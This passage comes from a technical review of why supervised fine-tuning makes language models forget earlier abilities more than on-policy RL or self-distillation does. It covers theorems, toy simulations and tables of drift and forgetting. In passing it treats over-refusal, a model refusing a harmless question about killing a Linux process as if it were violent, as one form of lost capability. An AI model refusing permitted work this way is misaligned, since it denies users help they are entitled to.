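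The theorem also requires $\Pi$ to be a convex family. The detailed proof uses an exponential family, in which log-probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from a normalising term. Neural networks do not in general form such a family, and Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal acknowledge that this may prevent exact convergence. The proof also assumes that every policy in the family gives every answer some probability, but also that the family contains a policy that is never wrong. A softmax model can only approach such a policy, so the result is best understood as describing a limit.

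The restriction to rewards of 0 and 1 matters because many answers can then be equally good, and training can favour those the base model was already likely to give. A reward model gives graded scores, and if one answer scores highest, the only optimal policy is to always give that answer, however unlikely it was under the base model. A penalty for moving away from the base model produces a compromise between reward and closeness, but the closeness then comes partly from the penalty.

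Finally, the base model must already be right sometimes. The smallest divergence is $-\ln p(S)$, which is 0.69 nats for a model that is right half the time, 4.6 for one right 1% of the time and 13.8 for one right once in a million attempts. RL would also have almost nothing to learn from in the last case, since even the 64 samples per prompt that Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal used would very rarely include a right answer.

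This condition can be hard to meet in safety training, where the base model may almost never refuse some kinds of request. ThinkSafe's added instruction makes refusals common, but the filtered answers then come from the model's distribution for a different prompt, so the lemma no longer guarantees that they are the safe answers closest to the model's distribution for the original prompt.

### From the new task to other abilities

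The theorem limits how far the model moves on the new task's prompts, but the alignment tax is a loss on other prompts. If a model kept a separate table of probabilities for every prompt, training on one prompt could never affect another, so neither SFT nor RL would cause forgetting. Forgetting happens because prompts share parameters, and the theorem does not model that sharing. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal report that divergence on the new task predicts forgetting in their experiments, but they acknowledge that they have no mechanism to explain why. They also measure the KL divergence with the base model first, whereas the theorem puts the trained model first.

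A theorem in *TMS* (2026) shows what a guarantee about other abilities would need. If each answer to a test prompt receives a score between 0 and 1, then

$$\big|\text{average score after} - \text{average score before}\big| \le \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \parallel \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)}\right],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the trained model and the average on the right is over the test prompts. If the divergence on every mathematics prompt is 0.005 nats, for example, the mathematics score can change by at most 10 percentage points. At 0.5 nats the bound is 100 points, which rules out nothing. A sharper standard inequality halves these limits, but an answer can contain hundreds of tokens whose divergences add up, so the useful range is still narrow.

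The bound uses divergence on the test prompts, whereas *RL's Razor* is about minimising divergence on the training prompts. Training could in principle change a model's outputs very little on training prompts about burglary but a great deal on test prompts about algebra.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) connects the two in a very small model, a linear softmax classifier that outputs a single token. In this model, SFT can cause forgetting even when every demonstration has the right meaning, because fitting the style of the demonstrations shifts the boundary between meanings that the model learned earlier. Exact policy gradient avoids this if all styles within each class start out equally likely. The same condition would stop A from gaining on B and C in the example above, since right answers that start out equally likely stay equally likely. A pretrained language model does not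 meet this condition, because it makes some styles much more likely than others. The analysis also assumes that all tasks share one rule for meaning, which may not be true of safety training.

### Old and new behaviour as two bell curves

Chen and colleagues explain the advantage of RL by the direction of the KL divergence that each method minimizes. SFT minimizes KL(target || model), while RL with a penalty for moving away from the starting model minimizes KL(model || target). The usual intuition is that SFT should forget less, because the first direction requires the model to cover the whole target, while the second lets it do well by settling on one part of the target and abandoning the rest.

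To test this intuition, they ran simulations in which behaviour is a position on a line. The target is a mixture of two Gaussian distributions (bell curves). The old curve represents existing abilities, is centred at −3 and has 75% of the probability. The new curve represents the task, is centred at 3.5 and has the other 25%. The simulated SFT learns from samples of the new curve, and the simulated RL learns from samples of the model. They measured learning as the increase in the model's overlap with the new curve, and forgetting as the decrease in its overlap with the old one, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

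| Model | Gain on the new curve | Old overlap lost, SFT | Old overlap lost, RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One curve, starting near the old one | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Two curves, one of them near the old one | 0.9 | 0.12 | Almost none |

If the model's distribution has a single peak, the usual intuition is correct. The peak has to leave the old region to reach the new one. SFT stretches the distribution toward the new region and leaves some probability on the old one, while RL moves the probability across more completely.

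With two curves, the model can learn the task by moving only the spare one, which starts at 0.5. In the simulated RL, samples from the model's old curve already fit the target, so that curve barely moves. In the simulated SFT, every example comes from the new region, so training gives the spare curve more weight. The two weights must sum to 1, so the old curve's weight falls.

In the two-curve simulation, SFT lost 0.12 with a learning rate of 0.15, while RL used a learning rate of 0.01. At the lower rate, SFT failed to learn the new curve. RL also began to forget when Chen and colleagues moved the new target further from the spare curve.

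Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turn the two-curve picture into theorems. Let $\beta$ be the weight that the model gives to its old curve. When the old and new curves do not overlap, the SFT objective on new data is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{new}} \parallel \text{model}) = \ln\frac{1}{1-\beta} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{new}} \parallel q_{\text{new}}),$$

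where $p_{\text{new}}$ is the true new curve and $q_{\text{new}}$ is the model's version of it. At $\beta = 0.75$ the first term is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, and it falls to zero at $\beta = 0$. The best solution for SFT is therefore to discard the old behaviour completely, even when the model already represents both curves perfectly. For the simulated RL, the best $\beta$ is whatever weight the target gives to the old curve. With overlapping curves, RL disturbs a correct old curve only slightly, and the disturbance shrinks exponentially as the curves move apart.

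These theorems also show that the comparison is uneven, because the RL target includes the old behaviour and the SFT data do not. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that if a fraction $\lambda$ of the SFT data comes from the old curve, the best weight becomes $\lambda$ instead of zero. In this model, including the old behaviour in the objective protects it, and off-policy data can do this too, as when OpenAI mixed pretraining text into RLHF. In real RL, the penalty for moving away from the starting model puts the old behaviour into the target. Yet Chen and colleagues found that GRPO usually caused little forgetting even without the penalty, so the two-curve model cannot be the whole explanation.

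Like a language model, the theoretical model has many separate kinds of behaviour, but it has no prompts. When a language model is given a mathematics prompt, a correct solution and a refusal to help a burglar hardly compete for probability, so learning the refusal need not make the solution less likely. The theoretical model fits better if forgetting occurs when a language model misidentifies the task a prompt calls for, an earlier hypothesis that Chen and colleagues draw on. Over-refusal is a plausible case, because a language model that classifies a question about killing a Linux process as a violent request gives a refusal probability that should have gone to a helpful answer. The theoretical model fits a loss of algebra skill less well.

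The simulations also give each curve its own centre and width, so moving one curve doesn't change the shape of the other. Neural networks don't have this separation built in. Chen and colleagues offer the simulations as intuition and say that the role of on-policy data still needs a theoretical explanation.

### Self-distillation on a graph of reasoning steps

*Learning without Overwriting* (Uemura and Suzuki, 2026) studies a model that learns several tasks in sequence, using parameters that the tasks share. The paper represents reasoning as a walk through a graph without loops. Each node is a state of the argument, such as an equation, and each edge is a possible next step. Nodes that differ only by routine rearrangement form a cluster, so steps within a cluster are easy and steps between clusters are difficult. A task consists of an input, a starting node and a target cluster. The model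 scores the available steps, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

For each update, both methods start from a correct path chosen at random. SFT raises the probability of every step on the path. In on-policy self-distillation, the student takes its own walk, and the teacher is the same model given a hint that lists only the path's steps between clusters. Uemura and Suzuki prove that the self-distillation update is zero except at nodes the student visited where a hinted step begins, so the probabilities of easy steps inside clusters never change.

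They use this to derive opposite results for the two methods. With self-distillation, later training never makes a correct between-cluster step of an earlier task less likely, and success on that task stays above a fixed bound. With SFT, further training drives the probability of conflicting old paths towards zero and does not change the probability of the other old paths. An old path is in conflict if it passes through a node from which the new task's correct paths also continue.

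They checked this in a simulation with four tasks, each of which had ten correct paths, and trained for two million updates per task. The table gives the probability of success after the last task.

| Task | Paths in conflict with later tasks | SFT | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.003 | 0.980 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.100 | 0.980 |
| 3 | 70% | 0.304 | 0.980 |
| 4 | None | 1.000 | 0.980 |

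After SFT, success on each old task is close to the share of its paths that had no conflict. Self-distillation forgets nothing, but it does slightly worse than SFT on the newest task. It never changes the easy steps, so it cannot correct the pretrained model's occasional wrong turns at those steps.

The guarantee for self-distillation mainly assumes that the pretrained model already finds the useful exits from each cluster reliably and that it gives every between-cluster step a small but non-zero probability. *RL's Razor* similarly requires the base model to be right sometimes. If the model rarely reaches one of the exits, it can master a task from the usual starting point and still fail when it starts from a state beyond that exit.

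The other assumption is that tasks with overlapping inputs never disagree about which between-cluster step is correct at a shared node. Conflicts can then arise only among the easy steps, which self-distillation by construction does not change. Uemura and Suzuki call the assumption strong but reasonable, arguing that similar tasks share reasoning. Safety training often violates it. For example, questions about killing a process and killing a neighbour have similar wording, but at the important step the model should help with the first and refuse the second.

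The retention also seems to depend more on the form of the hint than on the source of the data. SFT used every step of the path, while the self-distillation teacher received only the important ones. Under the same assumptions, applying the SFT loss only to the between-cluster steps would also leave the easy steps untouched, even though the model would still be copying someone else's path. Uemura and Suzuki also found the predicted pattern in a small test with Qwen3-1.7B, but they chose the training examples because SFT on them damaged the earlier skill.

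Self-distillation in general has no such guarantee. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) points out that the student's samples determine where the training applies, while the teacher determines what the student learns there. Let $B$ be the distribution of answers that the teacher's token-by-token targets produce, and let $Q$ be the distribution nearest to the base model $P_0$ with the same success rate as $B$. The paper proves that $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(B \parallel P_0)$ exceeds $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \parallel P_0)$ by $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(B \parallel Q)$, which is zero only when $B = Q$.

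In the earlier example, suppose the teacher is shown a worked solution of type C and assigns probabilities of 0.10, 0.05, 0.80 and 0.05 to A, B, C and the wrong answer. A student that matches this teacher is 1.9 nats from the base model. The nearest distribution with the same 95% success rate is only 0.5 nats away, so the teacher's extra weight on C adds 1.4 nats, even though every training sample came from the student. The theorem does not establish whether this extra drift causes extra forgetting, which depends on the measured link between the two.

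The drift that self-distillation adds therefore depends on what information the privileged context gives the teacher. If the context conveyed only that the answer is right, and the teacher updated its probabilities perfectly on that fact, its distribution would be the base model's own distribution restricted to right answers, which is the nearest distribution in Lemma 5.1. A worked solution also conveys a particular method and style. By this reasoning, a short safety instruction should move a model less than an example refusal, unless the instruction brings in a style of its own, which *EOPSA* reports can happen.

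## Whether distance from the starting model predicts forgetting

Theory gives some reason to expect that training on a model's own samples keeps it near its starting point. That only reduces the alignment tax if models that stay nearer also forget less. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal claim that they do, and call this an empirical forgetting law. For a starting model $\pi_0$, a trained model $\pi$ and prompts $x$ from the new task $\tau$, the law says that forgetting depends on the drift

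$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \tau}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x) \parallel \pi(\cdot \mid x))\big],$$

whatever method or settings produced the trained model.

The law would be very useful because it uses only prompts from the new task. Nobody can list everything a language model can do, so developers can't check every ability after each round of training. If the law held for safety training, a developer could use the model's answers to questions about burglary to estimate how much worse it had become at algebra.

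### A network that sorts odd digits from even ones

Language models are too expensive to train to completion hundreds of times, so Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal built a small test called ParityMNIST from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Given a picture of a digit, the network has to name a digit with the same parity (odd or even). For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. Each picture has several right answers, as a prompt to a language model does.

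They first trained a three-layer network on 500 digits and 500 clothing images from FashionMNIST, labeling each digit with a random digit of the same parity. They then continued training on digits alone and measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

The comparison included GRPO, with and without a KL penalty, and SFT on two arbitrary sets of labels. One set labels every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, and the other labels even digits 0 or 4 and odd digits 1 or 5. Training at 15 learning rates and saving checkpoints along the way produced about 500 models per method.

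At the same accuracy on parity, SFT forgot more than RL, and the two sets of labels gave different trade-offs. But when the researchers plotted forgetting against drift, models from SFT and RL fell on a single curve. A quadratic fit had an $R^2$ of 0.96, which means that drift accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. They fitted the same kind of curve to other candidates:

| Measure of change | $R^2$ |
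|---|---|
| KL(starting ∥ trained) | 0.96 |
| KL(trained ∥ starting) | 0.93 |
| Total variation between output distributions | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Parameters, L1 norm | 0.34 |
| Parameters, L2 norm weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Parameters, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Internal activations, L1 norm | 0.52 |
| Internal activations, L2 norm | 0.55 |

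Some networks changed their parameters a great deal without forgetting, and others forgot after small changes. The researchers also examined an earlier suggestion that RL forgets less because it changes few parameters. They traced these sparse updates to a 16-bit number format that rounds away small changes. In 32-bit training, the updates were no longer sparse and performance stayed the same.

Parameter changes predict forgetting no better in larger models. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned language models and tracked several norms of parameter change along with the loss on the new task. None of these measures clearly separated runs with catastrophic forgetting from runs without it. They did not test KL as a predictor.

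Drift and forgetting both tend to grow as training goes on, so they could be correlated for that reason alone. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal have some evidence against this explanation. They compared individual training steps and found that those with a larger KL shift on digits also pointed more towards a higher loss on clothing.

### Two checks on cause

A good fit doesn't show that drift causes forgetting, so the researchers also changed the drift deliberately. For each digit, they calculated the distribution over right answers with the smallest KL divergence from the starting network, then ran SFT on "oracle" labels sampled from it. Training on these labels caused less forgetting than RL and gave the best trade-off of any method they tried.

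The oracle is defined as the perfectly accurate distribution that minimises KL(starting ∥ oracle). This definition is technically flawed because the divergence is infinite for every candidate if the starting network gives wrong labels any probability, since a perfectly accurate candidate gives them none. Treating perfect accuracy as a limit fixes this, and the oracle is then the starting network's own distribution with the wrong answers filtered out.

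The second check was to run SFT on the outputs of a network already trained with RL. The student matched its teacher on both the digit and clothing tasks, within noise.

Together the two checks imply that forgetting depends on the distribution a model learns, and perhaps not on the algorithm used to learn it. They also complicate the case for on-policy data, because the oracle labels, a form of fixed self-generated data from the network before training, preserved more than fresh samples did.

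In Chen and colleagues' language models, stored answers had no such advantage over RL, perhaps because the models memorised them. ParityMNIST leaves less to memorise, since each answer is just one of ten labels. The toy test also favours the oracle because the oracle labels largely continue the network's original training on random labels of the right parity.

### Whether the order of the KL divergence matters

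The law uses the KL divergence with the starting model first, while the theorem about policy gradient puts it second, but both orders give the same ideal solution. For a fixed share of right answers, both divergences are smallest when the proportions within the right answers and within the wrong answers stay as they were in the starting model.

They can disagree about other solutions. In the earlier example, the right answers A, B and C start with probabilities 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Each trained model in this table is right 95% of the time.

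| Right answers after training | KL(starting ∥ trained), nats | KL(trained ∥ starting), nats |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C in their original proportions | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| C one time in a million, A and B in their original proportions | 1.36 | 0.59 |
| Equal shares of A, B and C | 0.93 | 0.72 |

Nearly losing answer C counts as a larger change than equalising the shares when the starting model comes first in the divergence, but as a smaller change when the trained model comes first. RL tends to concentrate on answers that were already common, so an RL-trained model could in principle be close to the starting model by the theorem's measure and far from it by the law's.

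In practice the mismatch seems to matter little. The two orders predicted forgetting almost equally well in ParityMNIST (0.96 and 0.93). Chen and colleagues also put the starting model first, and GRPO still had by far the smallest drift. The mismatch is a gap in the argument, but it probably doesn't explain the law's failures described below.

### How well the law holds in language models

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal report an $R^2$ of 0.71 for language models, using Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct trained on mathematics, science questions or tool use. They attribute the remaining scatter to noisy estimates of KL and accuracy, and point out that the errors of the fit average zero. But this is true of any least-squares fit with a constant term, so it doesn't rule out other causes of forgetting.

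Chen and colleagues tested the law on two small models and found a Pearson correlation of 0.52 between drift and forgetting, so a linear fit on drift explains only about 27% of the variation in forgetting. Self-SFT again trains on the model's own stored answers, and SFT trains on a larger model's. Each table cell gives the average drop on other tasks in percentage points, followed by the drift.

| Model and new task | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
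|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instruction following | 6.9 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 61.1 | 1.6 / 2.6 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | 34.6 / 39.3 | 28.9 / 48.4 | 0.3 / 4.1 |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.3 / 796.7 | 24.2 / 1254.7 | −0.6 / 70.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instruction following | 3.0 / 25.0 | 6.2 / 47.8 | 0.6 / 1.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | 14.0 / 3.0 | 11.9 / 9.2 | 0.5 / 0.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B, arithmetic puzzles | 19.5 / 896.1 | 29.5 / 846.6 | 0.9 / 34.9 |

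GRPO has the least drift and the least forgetting in every row, so the law holds for the large difference between RL and SFT. It fails for the smaller difference between SFT on a model's own stored answers and SFT on a stronger model's answers. Using the model's own answers led to less drift in five of the six rows but less forgetting in only three. In four rows, the kind of SFT with more drift led to less forgetting.

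The same amount of drift also doesn't correspond to the same amount of forgetting across tasks. After GRPO on arithmetic puzzles, Llama had a drift of 70.6 and no forgetting. After SFT on instruction following, it drifted less (61.1) but lost 26.2 points. Pooling the tasks probably lowers the overall correlation, but it doesn't explain the reversals within a row. Noise might explain some of them, since Chen and colleagues estimated each drift from only 100 examples.

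Later tests also gave mixed results. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on new documents. They correlated KL per token on the training material with losses in instruction following and mathematics. All four correlations were positive on invented news articles, from 0.22 to 0.54, but three of the four were negative on biomedical documents, as low as −0.55. Each correlation comes from only a handful of trained models, so chance could easily produce values of this size. The biomedical training also generally caused less forgetting, so there was less forgetting to predict.

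Davion and Rui (2026), in *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, trained 27 versions of Qwen2.5-7B by on-policy self-distillation, varying the task, the content of the teacher's extra text and who wrote it. They measured drift as KL(trained ∥ starting) on held-out prompts from the new task. The rank correlation between drift and the change in earlier abilities was −0.19 for drift per token and −0.48 for drift per answer. A strong version of the law that drift predicts forgetting would give a value near −1.

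This is a hard test for the law, because no version's average score on the earlier tasks changed by more than 3 points. It also exposes an ambiguity about whether to measure drift per token or per answer. Models that taught themselves logic puzzles from worked solutions drifted by up to 4.10 nats per token, the most in the study, but their answers were about five tokens long, so they drifted by only about 21 nats per answer. A mathematics model drifted by 0.09 nats per token but 40 nats per answer, because its answers were much longer. Across all 27 versions, the two measures had a rank correlation of −0.15, so which of two models drifted further can depend on the measure used.

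Drift on old tasks may not predict which model forgets more either. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) found that an RL model forgot less than an SFT model despite a larger KL divergence from the starting model. They suggest that RL preserved more of the attention heads the original model relied on. However, they studied one 3-billion-parameter model and began RL from the SFT model, rather than training both separately from the same start. They also measured KL on the old tasks' prompts, so the result does not test the law.

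Their result is compatible with the theorem in *TMS* that bounds the loss on a task by the KL divergence on that task's prompts. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a similar bound for RL. These bounds only set a maximum, and a model can move far from the starting model without losing anything.

### Evidence from alignment training

In safety research, the closest match to the law concerns the reverse of the alignment tax, in which a model loses alignment when it learns a new skill. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) trained models for safety with GRPO and then fine-tuned them on arithmetic word problems. Safety and helpfulness scores both fell as KL from the safety-trained model grew, and helpfulness dropped consistently once KL reached about 0.3 nats per token. But larger models lost less at a given KL, so KL alone does not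 predict how much a model will lose.

Two studies of safety or preference training show that a single measure of drift can be misleading. Sun, Liu and colleagues compared their safety-trained model with its starting point token by token. The two models diverged a lot throughout their answers to safety prompts but very little on general prompts. Apart from the drop in programming described earlier, the trained model lost little capability. If forgetting depended only on drift on the new task's prompts, the loss should have been larger. The low drift on general prompts seems a better explanation for the small loss.

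*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* studies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Averaged over eight runs, drift on reference answers from an extraction task rose from 0.022 to 0.083 nats per token and then levelled off, while the model's preference for the better answers kept growing. This drift is mild, yet the same training badly damaged performance on another task. The paper acknowledges that drift may have been larger on that task, so the result is mainly a reason to measure drift on more than one task.

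None of these studies directly tested whether the law holds for the alignment tax. That would require training a model for safety by several methods and checking whether drift from the starting model on the safety prompts predicts the capability loss.

### Learning rate, data source and KL penalties as one control

If the law held in general, a lower learning rate, training on the model's own text and a penalty for moving away from the starting model would all reduce forgetting by limiting drift. Developers could choose whichever used the fewest resources, and on-policy sampling would have no advantage over another method that produced the same drift. This seems to be true in ParityMNIST, since models trained with different learning rates, labels and losses lie on one curve.

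The evidence from larger models is partly consistent with this account. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) finds that learning rate predicts forgetting better than the source of the rollouts does. In work on robots, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) finds that preventing forgetting required combining on-policy RL with a large pretrained model and LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. Drift could explain either result, but neither shows that drift is the only factor.

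KL penalties provide a more direct test because they act on drift itself. Chen and colleagues trained models using GRPO with and without a KL penalty of strength 0.05. The balance between learning and forgetting was similar for every combination of model and task except the Llama models trained on instruction following. The penalty is therefore not the main reason that GRPO causes little forgetting. This doesn't contradict the law, because sampling from the current model may already keep drift so low that a penalty reduces it little further.

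A penalty should be able to help more with SFT, but Padmanabhan and colleagues got inconsistent results from adding one. When Qwen 2.5 3B learned the invented news, ordinary fine-tuning cut its mathematics score from 37.2 to 23.9, and the penalty kept it at 36.2. However, the penalty also lowered its score on the news from 44.6 to 37.4, so some of the protection may have come from learning less. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the penalty reduced the 25-point loss in mathematics by only 3 points. For Llama 3.1 8B, it slightly increased the loss in instruction following.

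Wang and colleagues' theoretical argument against self-distillation also relies on the law, but they assume it only for models that do equally well on the new task. This restriction makes their assumption more plausible than the original law. However, Davion and Rui found only a weak to moderate link between distance and forgetting across 27 self-distilled models, which were not matched on how much they had learned.

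## Experiments in which on-policy training forgets less

In several experiments, models that learned from their own fresh outputs kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while models that learned to copy stored answers lost many of them. The training taught skills such as answering chemistry questions, calling software tools or solving number puzzles. None of it taught a model to refuse harmful requests or to be honest, so the results are only indirect evidence about the alignment tax. Like studies of the alignment tax, though, these experiments test abilities that the training did not target.

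### Trade-off curves over many training runs

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared SFT with GRPO by training Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, undergraduate-level chemistry or tool use. In the tool-use task, the model reads a description of software functions and a user's request, then must write the correct function call. Both methods used the same prompts. GRPO gave a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. SFT needs answers to copy, so for mathematics the researchers sampled up to 16 answers per question from DeepSeek-R1 and kept one that reached the right result. They collected the chemistry answers from GPT-4o in the same way.

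Six benchmarks measured forgetting. They cover common sense, general knowledge, popular misconceptions, instruction following and Python coding.

The researchers trained dozens of models with different learning rates, batch sizes, schedules and numbers of epochs. For each method, they found the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both the new task and the old ones. They then fitted a curve to the models within 2 points of this frontier. The two curves can be used to compare the methods' old-task performance at the same new-task accuracy.

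The GRPO curve is almost flat, meaning that scores on the old benchmarks barely change as accuracy on the new task rises. The SFT curve falls, and in mathematics even a small gain on the new task comes with a sharp drop in the old benchmark scores. In chemistry and tool use, SFT preserves more of the old abilities when new-task accuracy is modest, but they decline quickly as that accuracy gets high.

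The researchers found the same pattern in OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a simulated robot. They trained it to pick up a can and tested whether it could still open and close drawers. They also repeated the SFT runs on chemistry with Qwen models of 7 and 14 billion parameters. The larger models started with better general abilities, but training them to high accuracy in chemistry still considerably reduced those abilities. The researchers did not repeat the GRPO runs at those sizes.

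Another measurement suggests that the SFT losses go beyond a change in answer format. The researchers took models with similar accuracy on the new task and compared their internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs. The GRPO model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56, where 1 means that the relations between paragraphs are the same as in the starting model. A model that had only changed its answer format would probably have scored higher than 0.56, though altered representations do not prove that knowledge is gone.

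The SFT sweep stopped at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, so the curves leave out gentler SFT, and some later re-runs dispute the result.

### Gains and losses in 7- and 8-billion-parameter models

Chen and colleagues trained models on instruction following, on MMLU and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. They trained for two epochs on 10,000 to 13,000 prompts per task. SFT again used filtered answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. REINFORCE is an older RL method that uses each answer's reward directly, without comparing it with the other answers in a group. Each cell gives the gain on the new task, followed by the drop elsewhere, in percentage points. The drop is the average decrease in score across the tasks the model did not train on, a mathematics test and two safety tests.

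| Model and new task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction following | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction following | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
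| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

When Llama was trained on MMLU, SFT gained 11.1 points but lost 38.5 on other tasks, while GRPO gained 14.6 and lost nothing. GRPO also learned far more than SFT on Countdown without forgetting. In both cases GRPO improved more on the task it was trained on, so lighter training cannot explain why it forgot less.

Instruction following is the new task closest to alignment training, but its results are harder to interpret. SFT gained about 7 points more than GRPO with both models, so part of its extra forgetting may come from learning more. It is also the only task on which GRPO caused a noticeable loss, 3.4 points for Llama.

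The average drop includes the two safety tests, so part of it may be lost alignment and not lost capability.

Chen and colleagues also tested ordinary conversation with AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's replies to those of GPT-4. Llama 3.1 8B started with a win rate of 41.6%, which fell to 23.5% after SFT on instruction following, 11.6% after SFT on MMLU and 0.0% after SFT on Countdown. After RL on the same tasks, it was 43.1%, 41.2% and 42.0%. Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 36.5% to 0.4% after SFT on Countdown. A win rate of zero probably means that the model had stopped writing conversational replies, a serious fault but perhaps easier to reverse than lost knowledge.

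### Fresh sampling or learning from mistakes

GRPO and SFT train on text from different sources, and GRPO also learns from wrong answers. It gives each answer an advantage, which in its simplest form is the answer's reward minus the average reward of its group. If two of five answers are right, the average is 0.4, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.6 and each wrong one −0.4. The update then makes the wrong answers less likely. If all five are right or all five are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect on the update.

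Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, also found that RL forgets less than SFT, but they explain it differently. Chen and colleagues describe their explanation as an implicit restraint on the updates that comes from a particular way of estimating the advantage, while Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal describe it as learning from negative examples. On either reading, sampling from the current model would not itself protect old abilities.

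To test this, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared four methods on the chemistry task:

| Source of the answers | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The current model | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Other models | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce gives right answers a weight of 1 and wrong answers a weight of 0, which amounts to SFT on right answers that the current model has just produced. SimPO learns from pairs. For a right answer $y_w$ and a wrong answer $y_l$ to the same question, its loss is

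$$-\log\sigma\big(\log\pi(y_w \mid x) - \log\pi(y_l \mid x) - 1\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss shrinks as the model comes to prefer the right answer. The right answers were those used for SFT, and another model supplied the wrong ones.

1–0 Reinforce, which uses RL without negative examples, had a similar trade-off to GRPO. SimPO, which adds negative examples to off-policy training, had a similar trade-off to SFT. Negative examples therefore had little effect on retention in either setting. The two on-policy methods, GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce, also reached a given accuracy with less KL divergence from the starting model.

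This is good evidence against negative examples as the main cause, although it comes from one model and one task. But both off-policy methods used text from other models, and no method used stored answers from the model being trained. The advantage of GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce could therefore come from using the model's own text or from generating the text during training.

Chen and colleagues use the REINFORCE results in their table to answer Lai and colleagues. REINFORCE does not subtract a group average, yet it forgot far less than SFT. The most convincing case is Qwen on Countdown, where REINFORCE and SFT made similar gains (11.9 and 10.4 points), but SFT lost 29.2 points elsewhere and REINFORCE lost none. In several other rows, REINFORCE learned much less than GRPO, so its low forgetting is less impressive there.

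The advantage estimate may still reduce forgetting somewhat. On instruction following with Llama, REINFORCE and GRPO made almost the same gain, but REINFORCE lost 7.7 points and GRPO lost 3.4. The advantage estimate could account for a difference of that size, but not for the drops of 14.6 to 38.5 points that SFT caused on MMLU and Countdown.

### How fresh the model's own answers must be

For Self-SFT, Chen and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt from the starting model and kept all the correct ones. Their smaller models mostly forgot a great deal after training on this fixed text. In their 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, Self-SFT also caused significantly more forgetting than GRPO for similar gains. A learning rate ten times lower reduced the forgetting, but the model did not reach the same accuracy on the new task even when trained for ten epochs instead of two.

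With rewards of 0 and 1, REINFORCE, like Self-SFT, learns only from the model's own correct answers. The main difference is that REINFORCE samples them from the current model throughout training. The amount of distinct text differs only modestly. Over two epochs with five rollouts per prompt, an RL run generates ten answers to each prompt, while Self-SFT trains on at most five, twice each.

Iterative-SFT, which samples new answers from the model at the start of each epoch, lies between the two. Chen and colleagues tested it on instruction following and MMLU with Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, training until accuracy on the new task matched that of ordinary SFT. The models forgot at most slightly more than they did under GRPO, even though they trained for more epochs than the SFT models. This may be the most useful result in the series for developers, because sampling once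 per epoch is much simpler than sampling at every step. Chen and colleagues did not report results of Iterative-SFT for Llama models or for Countdown, where Self-SFT caused some of its worst forgetting.

They also saved the answers that a model produced during a GRPO run and used them for SFT. The resulting model gained slightly less than the one trained with GRPO and forgot slightly more. The saved text is off-policy by the strict definition, since the model that learns from it is not the one that generated it. Like fresh data, though, it comes from a series of models, each trained a little further than the last.

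*TMS* applies a similar idea without rewards. The method first saves ten checkpoints during an ordinary training run, and each checkpoint answers every training prompt. A new copy of the starting model then learns from a random mixture of these answers, with a quarter of the weight on the original reference answers. The paper reports better retention than with ordinary or iterative SFT, but worse than with RL. Training on answers from nearby versions of the model thus seems to give part of the benefit of sampling from the model as it trains.

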